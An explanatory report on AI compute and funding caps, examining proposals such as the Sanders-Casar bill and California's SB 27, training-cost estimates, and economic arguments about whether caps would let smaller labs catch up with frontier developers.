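# Would limits on AI compute or funding reduce investment in AI research, and would they help smaller labs compete?

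## What a limit on AI compute or funding would restrict

Limits on AI compute are laws or agreements that restrict how much computing power a developer may use to build an AI system. Limits on AI funding restrict the money that pays for chips and staff. The people who propose these limits mostly want to delay systems they think are dangerous. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" the frontier of AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built. Effects on investment and competition are a by-product of that aim, and they are hard to predict because no country has yet put a general cap on AI training into force.

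### Compute, and why developers buy so much of it

An AI model is a long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer works through a very large body of data and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model's predictions get better. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a user's question. The unit of computation for both is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it for its users. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and each step up in the exponent, called an "order of magnitude", multiplies the figure by ten.

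A FLOP count measures the total operations performed, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the count to the distance a car has driven. A hypothetical cluster of chips that performs 10^19 operations a second would reach 10^25 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and could do so about thirty times a year.

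Developers have used bigger training runs to make models more capable because the gains were unusually predictable. Researchers found "scaling laws", under which a model's error on data it has not seen falls smoothly as training compute, data and parameters grow together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and that performance rose well above chance only at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Still, a company that spent more could expect a better model. Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, faster than computation got cheaper, so the cost of training a leading model rose steeply. The developers that kept up are the frontier labs, whose models are among the most capable available.

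A fixed limit on training compute would restrict capability less over time, unless it were repeatedly lowered, because better methods reach the same capability with less compute. The same article cites estimates that this algorithmic progress has been equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate held, three years would bring four doublings, and a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP could build a model that would have needed 1.6×10^26 FLOP with the methods of three years earlier.

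### The forms a restriction can take

A training cap is a legal or agreed maximum on the compute of a single training run. A hardware cap is a maximum on the computing capacity that one organisation may hold or use. Their effects can be quite different. Under a training cap of 10^25 FLOP, the owner of the hypothetical cluster could keep every chip and train thirty models a year at the limit, or train one and rent out the cluster for the rest of the year. Under a hardware cap that froze the cluster at its present size, the owner could spend the whole year training one model, using about 3×10^26 FLOP.

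A tax on compute raises the price of each operation or chip but lets developers decide how much to buy. Tradable allowances fix the total amount of compute and let developers buy and sell shares of it. A limit on funding can ban funding for a particular kind of work, wherever it happens, or ban investment in AI companies in particular countries. Neither ban restricts a developer that can fund its work from its own revenue, unless the law also forbids the work itself.

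A cap's effect depends on its level. A cap is binding if at least one developer would otherwise exceed it. Investment is redirected when a restriction keeps money out of one use and that money moves to another use, firm or country.

Laws already in force set reporting thresholds rather than limits on training. Above a threshold, measured in compute or revenue, a developer has extra duties but may still proceed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first such threshold, but President Trump revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model above that level poses systemic risk and requires its developer to evaluate it and report serious incidents. California and New York have also passed laws that put safety and reporting duties on large developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends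 using thresholds this way, as a filter that triggers scrutiny and spares small companies and universities.

Reporting thresholds and caps both depend on which compute is counted. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general knowledge. The EU's count also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The choice of what to count determines which developers must report under a threshold, and how much compute a developer can move into stages the law doesn't count under a cap.

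A natural ceiling, unlike a legal cap, is the point beyond which more training compute is no longer worth its cost. It might come from a shortage of chips or from the difficulty of making so many processors work in parallel. Data could also run short, and researchers have estimated that language models will use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Forecasts of such ceilings tend to change. An analysis from 2018 estimated that growth in training compute would end by 2028 at the latest, and a repeat in 2022 with better data put the end between 2030 and 2040. The distinction matters for investment because more spending on training would no longer be worthwhile at a natural ceiling, but it would be under a binding cap, which leaves the developer with unspent money and a reason to look for the nearest substitute.

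### The proposals and their numbers

The strictest of the well-known designs is a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, two advocates of AI regulation. States would prohibit any system, civilian or military, above a "Moratorium Threshold" that starts at 10^24 FLOP. Developers could build systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP if they followed rules on matters such as information security and outside audits. The invented cluster would reach the upper limit in a little over a day. States would report where they hold large concentrations of advanced chips. They would also meet at least once a year to review the moratorium level, because Miotti and Wasil expected algorithmic progress to make dangerous systems cheaper to build. The treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications, and a state could leave on six months' notice.

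Another proposal, which circulated on an online forum, would limit growth instead of size. Training compute would increase by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 58 percent, a year until 2050. The proposal was modeled on the 2°C target in climate policy, a simple number for governments and companies to rally around. The schedule allows 10^24 FLOP in 2022, 10^25 in 2027 and ten times more every five years after that. At the historical pace of four- to fivefold a year, training compute would have grown 1,000- to 3,000-fold in five years. The schedule would not have allowed a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, until about 2029.

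The most far-reaching proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks or could bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on "advanced" systems, which its official summary defines as those trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause, in effect a temporary cap on training compute, would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. A licensing system would follow, under which companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before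 development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by the sponsors, lists penalties of a "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

The bill would also restrict funding. Nobody could develop, possess, deploy or fund a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile but specific critique, points out that the sponsors described current models as able to automate such research. If a court agreed that they can, the clause would cover existing systems and anyone who funds them, and the 10^25 figure would matter much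 less.

By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

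Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. The bill would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress legislates on the dangers of AI. It would freeze the growth of capacity across the country without setting a maximum for any one company.

The newest proposal, California's SB 27, was introduced on December 8, 2026. Starting in April 2027, it would limit the percentage of its compute that a "very large frontier developer" may devote to frontier research and development. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the limit would apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on such work in the past year. The bill does not yet specify the percentage. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of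 its co-sponsors, but they see large gaps in it. A company might do its research with models below 10^25 FLOP, which the bill exempts, or hand the work to startups that the cap doesn't cover. SB 27 also contains a deployment lag, which would not limit a lab's compute budget. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes this kind of rule as making a lab wait a set number of months before it uses a new model for its own AI research.

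### Three kinds of spending

"Investment in AI research" can refer to at least three kinds of spending. The first is spending on large training runs, which a training cap restricts directly. The second is total spending on AI, most of which goes into data centers that can train a model one month and serve customers the next. The third is spending on research itself, which includes researchers' salaries and the many small experiments they run to test new methods.

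Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year, and a training cap forces it to shrink its largest runs. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| Use of the money | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Research staff and small experiments | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Data centers and inference for customers | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.6 |

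The lab cut spending on large runs by two thirds, which freed $2 billion. It put $1 billion of that into the search for better methods, raising research spending by half, and $0.6 billion into serving customers. It returned the remaining $0.4 billion to shareholders, so total spending fell by 4 percent. Under the same cap, investors could just as easily have lost interest, taken back the whole $2 billion and also cut research to $1.5 billion. Every kind of spending in the table except customer service would then have fallen.

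Whether a cap reduces research spending can also depend on how research is defined. SB 27 counts training runs as part of research and development. By that definition, research spending at the lab in the table fell from $5 billion to $4 billion after the cap, even though no researchers lost their jobs. From here on, "research spending" excludes the large training runs unless otherwise noted.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a similar illustration, using a hypothetical company that devotes 64 percent of its compute to making its models more capable, 19 percent to serving customers, and 4 percent to research on other subjects, such as safety. After a cap on the first use, its share falls to 19 percent, while the share for serving customers rises to 51 percent and the share for other research rises to 11 percent. The example assumes that the company's total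 compute stays the same, but a real company might buy fewer chips if it could no longer use them for the purpose it valued most.

### The levelling argument and the funding counterargument

The argument that a cap would help smaller labs is that frontier training runs cost more than most developers can raise, so a binding cap would stop the largest labs from outspending everyone else. Smaller labs could then reach the capped scale and catch up, as could the projects behind open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

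The counterargument on funding is that investors put money into AI because they expect to profit, and a limit on one input would leave them many other ways to do so. They would keep funding the same companies, or move their money to inference, better methods and other AI work.

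## How the cost of training limits who can compete

The argument that limits would help smaller labs compete assumes that these labs stay behind because they can't pay for large training runs. The price of a single run is a smaller part of the barrier than it seems, because the research around the run costs several times as much. Economists and legal scholars disagree about whether even this larger cost keeps rivals out.

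### What a frontier model costs

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated training costs for 45 models that had ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. Its estimates, which included hardware depreciation and electricity, showed the cost of a frontier run growing 2.4-fold a year. Pricing the runs at cloud rental rates gives figures about twice as high on average. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a newer series that uses Epoch AI's data, estimates that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. That increase, over a little more than three years, means the cost about doubled each year, somewhat slower growth than the 2024 study found.

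Before the final training run of a model, a lab tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs of released models. They found that final runs also took a minority of this spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their figures in stock market filings. The share was about 23 percent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent in a year, and 12 percent of Z.ai's $216 million.

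Denain and Wu's method can also estimate the cost of a training run at a compute cap. They divide the FLOP in a run by the number that a chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. The chip they assume peaks at about 10^15 FLOP a second, achieves 15 to 35 percent of that during most training, and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At the middle of both ranges, 10^25 FLOP would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost about $25 million. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, uses chips less efficiently and would cost more. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would begin at 10^25 FLOP, and MiniMax and Z.ai already spend roughly $25 million on final runs each year.

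Total budgets are much further apart. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what a newcomer would need to build a model, but they show how much money the leaders could redirect if a cap restricted only their largest training runs.

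### Why high fixed costs could leave only a few firms

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that AI's cost structure tends to concentrate the industry in a few firms. Pre-training is a fixed cost, the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Adapting the model to a particular use adds a smaller fixed cost, and answering each additional question costs little. The average cost per user therefore falls as the number of users grows, so the lab with the most users can charge the least. A lab can also spread the same fixed cost over many products, because a single model can write code, edit text and plan holidays.

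The average cost per user is F/n + c, where F is the fixed cost, n is the number of users and c is the cost of serving one user. The table gives this average in dollars a year, using invented figures and setting c at $20.

| Users | Fixed cost of $1 billion | Fixed cost of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 120 | 520 |
| 100 million | 30 | 70 |
| 500 million | 22 | 30 |

At a price of $40, the lab with 500 million users makes a profit in both columns, and the lab with 10 million loses money in both. A lab breaks even at that price with 50 million users if its fixed cost is $1 billion, and with 250 million if it is $5 billion. A market of a billion users would therefore have room for twenty labs in the first case and only four in the second. If the fixed cost kept rising while the market stayed the same size, one firm would eventually be able to serve everyone more cheaply than two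 could, which economists call a natural monopoly.

Korinek and Vipra say, however, that it is unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits will grow faster. When they wrote, spending on compute for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, and they noted that a simple extrapolation might lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. If spending instead doubles each year, as it has more recently, the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost several billion dollars. There would then be less pressure for the market to concentrate in a few firms, at least considering only the cost of the run itself.

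Competition was fierce when Korinek and Vipra wrote. Sixteen labs had models that beat the original GPT-4, xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. But Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms went through similar years of losses before only one or a few companies remained, so the AI industry could still become concentrated. They think the rising cost of staying in the market contributed to several deals in 2024, such as the one in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller lab.

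### When firms choose their own fixed costs

A lab can choose whether to spend $50 million or $500 million on a training run. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained how such choices can drive up the cost of competing. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market, and it is endogenous if the firm decides how much to spend. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, but spending more on the plant won't make the salt much more attractive to buyers, so when demand grows, more producers can stay in business. In other industries, a firm can spend a fixed sum on advertising or research that makes its product more attractive to every buyer. This spending is more worthwhile in a larger market because the better product sells to more people. Rivals then have to match it, which uses up money that could have supported new entrants.

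Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets tended to be less concentrated in industries where firms advertised little. He found no such pattern in industries with heavy advertising, where a few firms could dominate even a very large market.

A simplified version of the theory shows how a cap might make room for more firms. In a standard model of competition, each of N equal firms takes 1/N of the market's sales and keeps 1/N of its own revenue after running costs. If total sales are S, each firm has S/N² left to pay for training. Suppose four firms share sales of $16 billion, and each spends the $1 billion it has left on training. Sales then grow to $160 billion. If a cap kept the cost of training at $1 billion, the market could support twelve firms, each with $1.1 billion left to pay for it. Without a cap, the original four firms in Sutton's model raise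 their training budgets to $10 billion each, and there is still no room for a fifth.

A cap of $1 billion on each firm's training budget would let the market support the twelve firms and would cut the industry's total spending on training from $40 billion to $12 billion. This is about the best theoretical case for the argument that limits help smaller labs compete, and it depends on training being the only way to buy quality. If a lab could get much the same improvement by spending the other $9 billion on researchers and experiments, firms would keep outspending each other there and their number would drop back towards four.

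So far, AI has developed more like Sutton's heavily advertised foods than like salt. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the generative AI market was worth $3 billion in 2023, and by late 2026 Anthropic alone was spending about three times that on compute in a quarter. Yet Epoch AI counted only five labs at the frontier of compute at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. A few years of rapid growth aren't enough to establish this pattern, because investors have been covering losses in the hope of later profits and the number of labs may still change.

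### The argument that followers keep the market open

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in the law-review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that a fixed cost excludes rivals only if it is large compared with the market. They add a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 to roughly $5 billion for running OpenAI's models, and compare the total with expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. On those numbers, there is plenty of room for competitors.

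The comparison leaves out most of the fixed cost. A year earlier, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute, by Denain and Wu's estimate. Using that figure in place of the $1 billion raises the total to $10 billion before salaries. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier labs lose money, which they attribute mostly to heavy investment in research and growth, but a new rival at the frontier would have to make much the same investment.

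The argument that high training costs don't keep competitors out is more persuasive for labs that stay slightly behind the leaders. By one estimate, better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given ability every eight months, so a $1 billion model would cost $125 million to match after two years. If the price of laying railroad track fell that fast, the first company to build a line could not keep others out for long.

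The returns to compute also diminish. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error fell with roughly the 0.05 power of training compute. On that curve, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's compute has an error only about 12 percent higher. It is harder to say whether customers would notice, because a small difference in prediction error can determine whether a model completes a long task.

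Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese lab DeepSeek. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4. DeepSeek reported that training V3, a clearly better model released 21 months later, cost just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure excluded the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million because the research is done.

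Leading labs can use cheaper training methods too. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, conclude that efficient designs like DeepSeek's reduce the need for compute at the margin but don't remove the advantages of huge clusters and private data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines which savings help labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute more than they help the leaders. New ideas probably don't favor the smaller labs, because testing ideas takes compute and the richest labs can pay for the best researchers. Copying helps both groups, since large labs read small labs' papers.

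The exception is distillation, which loosely means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. By the essay's rough guess, distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The savings also have limits. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent on a test of graduate-level science and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent, compared with 72 percent for R1. A leader can also cut off distillation by keeping its best model private or offering it only to selected customers.

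### How far behind the followers are

The best measurements of how far other developers trail the leaders are for open-weight models. Epoch AI, using an index that combines the results of many tests, found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The developers of open-weight models are not all small, however. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has released many such models.

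Comparing two models in that data comes close to a direct test of how much spending more on training improves a model. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, in January 2026. It scored 148 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train, while Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6×10^25. At the chip prices above, that compute would cost about $15 million for Kimi K2.5 and $170 million for GPT-5.

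Tests that developers can't see in advance suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) used 17 benchmarks to measure how many months open models took to match a score once a closed model had reached it. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. It was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Ihle and colleagues suspect that some developers of open models train for the public tests, which would make those models look better than they are. The private tests may make open models look worse than they are, because outside companies often host the models for these tests and sometimes run them badly.

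More recent figures fall between these estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The institute's earlier internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the same model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. The two assessments are compatible because models now improve a lot in half a year.

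The lag between open and closed models also grows and shrinks in cycles. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, describes open models closing in on GPT-4 in late 2023 before OpenAI's next releases pulled ahead. DeepSeek had nearly matched those releases by December 2024. The gap would therefore be much wider if a cap took effect just after the closed labs pulled ahead than if it took effect a year later.

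A lead of several months may be worth almost nothing for routine work. Mozilla's chief technology officer said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. For work that only the newest model can do, the leader can charge close to what the work is worth until a competitor's model can do it too. If such work were worth $10 billion a year, a six-month lead would bring in at most $5 billion, which is ten times the cost of a $500 million training run but only about equal to what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

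Customers seem to pay heavily for the best models. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, although the best Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag can't explain the whole revenue gap. Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, so revenue understates how much people use these models, and some foreign customers may avoid Chinese suppliers for other reasons.

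### What a cap could change

If Korinek and Vipra are right about fixed costs, a training cap would help small labs only to the extent that those costs come from the training run itself. A lab with OpenAI's 2024 proportions would spend $4.5 billion on other research compute and $500 million on final runs. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a single final run would cost it about $25 million. With 10 million users and the same $20 serving cost as before, its average cost per user would fall from $520 to about $470, still far above a competitive price. The saving would be much larger if labs at the cap could copy each other's methods and skip most of the research. A hardware cap would directly limit spending on research compute, because experiments and final runs use the same chips.

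Under Sutton's theory, a cap could make room for more firms, but only while large training runs remain by far the best way to improve quality. About 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, which suggests that the leading firms already have other uses for the money.

If Goldstein and Salib are right, a cap would do little to make entry cheaper, because building a model slightly behind the frontier is already cheap. The compute figures support them. Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, all open-weight models from the winter of 2025–26, each took between 4×10^24 and 6×10^24 FLOP to train. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed all three and, if Epoch AI's estimate is right, prohibited GPT-5. The 10^24 limit in Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would have prohibited all four. The higher cap would therefore help these three developers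 by holding back their larger rivals, but it would not lower their own training costs. They could catch up with leaders held at the cap, but they would no longer have a stronger model to distill from.

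## How a ceiling changes the gap between large and small labs

Even without a cap, better chips and methods make a model of a given ability cheaper to train every year. One result is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The cost of training a model to correctly classify 93 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

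The same savings also let any given budget buy a better model than before, which is called the "performance effect". The leaders benefit from this too, so a small lab can reach last year's frontier cheaply and still be behind this year's. The leaders have also raised their budgets much faster than other developers. Judging what a cap would add therefore requires knowing how the gap would develop without it.

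### Diminishing returns without a cap

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap will eventually shrink anyway. By "meek" models they mean ones that a developer trains on a small, fixed budget. Their argument starts from a scaling law:

L = A·C^(−α) + L0

Here C is training compute and L is the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next piece of text. L0 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Gundlach and colleagues use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7. With these values, a run of 10^25 FLOP ends with a loss about 0.14 above the floor, and a run of 10^27 ends about 0.07 above it. A hundred times the compute halves the distance to the floor but lowers the total loss by only 4 percent.

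The analysis then includes growth in compute over time. Each year, hardware delivers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Every lab gets both gains, and the leader also multiplies its budget by 3.57 each year. Effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for better methods, therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for a small lab with a flat budget and 14-fold for the leader. Under the scaling law, the small lab's distance from the floor shrinks by 19 percent a year and the leader's by 34 percent. The table applies these rates to two labs that each start with a $1,000 run of 10^20 FLOP.

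| Year | Leader's budget (small lab = 1) | Small lab's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 336,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap widens at first because the leader reduces its error faster. But the leader's error can't go below the floor, so the gap can never be larger than the small lab's distance from the floor, and that distance keeps shrinking. By year ten, the leader spends over $300 million on a run and is only 0.09 ahead.

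Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln[ln(h·m·k) / ln(h·m)] / (α·ln k)

Here h, m and k are the yearly gains from hardware, methods and the leader's growing budget. With the values above, the peak comes about 3.3 years after the small lab could last afford a frontier model. With an older estimate of the exponent α, 0.057, it would come after about a decade.

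Gundlach and colleagues also tried halting the growth of the leader's budget after five years, and the gap changed little. In the table, it would be 0.06 at year ten instead of 0.09. If loss were all that mattered, a limit on the leaders' spending would only slightly speed up a convergence already under way.

The evidence for this convergence is thin. On a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (fragments of words) had quickly closed in on the best models at any price. That comparison fixes the price of using a model, so it is weak evidence about the cost of training one. When they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. The theory also covers only models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text.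 Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, through which a model can acquire skills that the text doesn't contain.

### Measures on which the leader keeps pulling away

The same MIT group later found that its result depends on how ability is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that labs converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of exam questions a model answers correctly, as long as better hardware and methods keep raising the small lab's effective compute. Labs do not converge on most measures without an upper limit.

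The length of task that a model can complete has no upper limit. Suppose a model must get every step of a task right. If the leader's model makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. If the small lab's model makes a mistake on 2 percent, it has an even chance of finishing a 34-step task. Suppose the error rates later fall to 0.1 and 0.4 percent. Those task lengths rise to 693 and 173 steps. The difference in accuracy per step has shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.3, but the gap in task length has grown from 35 steps to 520.

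Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with data from METR, an organization that measures how long the tasks a model can complete half the time would take a person. Their stylized projection starts a leader and a small lab at GPT-4's level in March 2023. With their constants, the leader's advantage in success rate on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and falls below 3 points after ten. Between those two dates, its advantage in task length grows from about 5 hours to about 14,000 hours.

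They also work out which measures without an upper limit still converge. The gap between the labs disappears only if the measure rises more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The first logarithm roughly counts zeros, so it turns 10^25 into 25. Both labs add zeros at a steady rate, and with Gundlach and colleagues' numbers the leader adds nearly twice as many each year, so in the long run its count is about 1.9 times the small lab's. The second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so a measure that rises in step with log log C ends up with a fixed gap. Very few useful measures would rise more slowly than that, because log log C goes from 1 to 2 only when compute goes from 10^10 to 10^100.

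The right measure depends on what customers want. An engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours cares about its success rate on tasks of that length. That rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the engineer will eventually see little reason to pay for the leader's model. An engineer who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep having a reason to pay for it. Customers can value reliability in either way. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that each halving of a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute, so a customer who values every halving equally will always see a benefit from the leader's extra compute.

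In some markets, only a model's rank matters. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of algorithmic trading and lawsuits, where a slightly better model can win most of the reward. A small lab in such a market could nearly match the leader's scores and still get almost no business.

### How long a small lab needs to reach a cap

All of these results assume that the leader's compute keeps growing faster than the small lab's. A training cap would stop that growth and give the small lab a fixed target. Suppose a run at the cap costs R times what the small lab can now spend on one. Each year hardware makes the run cheaper by a factor of h, and the lab's budget grows by a factor of b. After T years, the lab can buy (h·b)^T times as much compute as before. It can afford a run at the cap once that number equals R, which gives

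T = ln(R) / ln(h·b)

The table shows T in years for h = 1.4. In the last column, the small lab's budget grows at the same rate that Gundlach and colleagues assume for the leaders' budgets.

| Cost of a run at the cap, divided by the lab's budget (R) | Flat budget | Budget doubles yearly | Budget grows 3.57-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 13.7 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

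A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $25 million at the chip prices in the last section, so R = 100 describes a lab that can spend $250,000 on its largest run. Even if its budget doubled every year, the lab would need four and a half years to reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP. MiniMax and Z.ai can already afford a run of that size. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, or about $250 million, R would be between 8 and 10 for these two companies. They would need six to seven years to reach it with flat budgets, or about two years if their budgets doubled every year. In both examples, cheaper hardware alone closes the gap slowly, and a small lab's chances of reaching the cap depend mostly on whether it can keep raising money.

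Better methods don't appear in the formula because they don't make the operations in a full-sized run any cheaper to buy.

Once both labs train at the cap with the same methods, they have the same effective compute, so their models perform equally well on every measure that depends on training, including those with no upper limit. The log log C boundary no longer applies, because it describes labs whose compute grows at different rates. In theory, then, a fixed cap helps small labs more than diminishing returns do. It would eventually close the gap in task length as well as exam scores, although the leader could still spend more on running its model.

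### What happens if the leader has better methods

However, the labs may not use the same methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates the separate effects of compute and methods, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compares the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, with their training compute, release dates and developers. For frontier models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance.

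That suggests the leaders are ahead mainly because they have more compute, which seems to favor a cap. But compute explains so much partly because it varied so much. The best model at the end of the period used about 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start, while methods that spread across the field improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. If labs all trained at the same cap, compute would explain none of the remaining gap between them, and methods would explain much more of it.

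Methods can differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Efficiency also varied within companies, by a factor of 41 between models near the top and bottom of the range. These efficiency estimates include everything that compute and release date don't explain, such as better data and help from stronger models. Mertens and colleagues also found weak evidence that the biggest advantages belong to developers of smaller models, so Microsoft's advantage may not carry over to a training run at the cap.

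A smaller advantage in methods would still matter. In Gundlach and colleagues' scaling law, using compute ten times as efficiently has the same effect as having ten times as much of it. At a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a lab whose methods were ten times as efficient as its rivals' would have a loss 0.04 lower than theirs, more than half of the 0.07 lead it would get from a hundred times their compute. If its private methods also improved faster than everyone else's, its effective compute would keep growing faster than theirs under the cap, and it would pull away again on measures without an upper limit, as it would with a faster-growing budget.

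Labs have become more secretive about their methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. Some methods still spread when employees change companies or other labs discover them independently.

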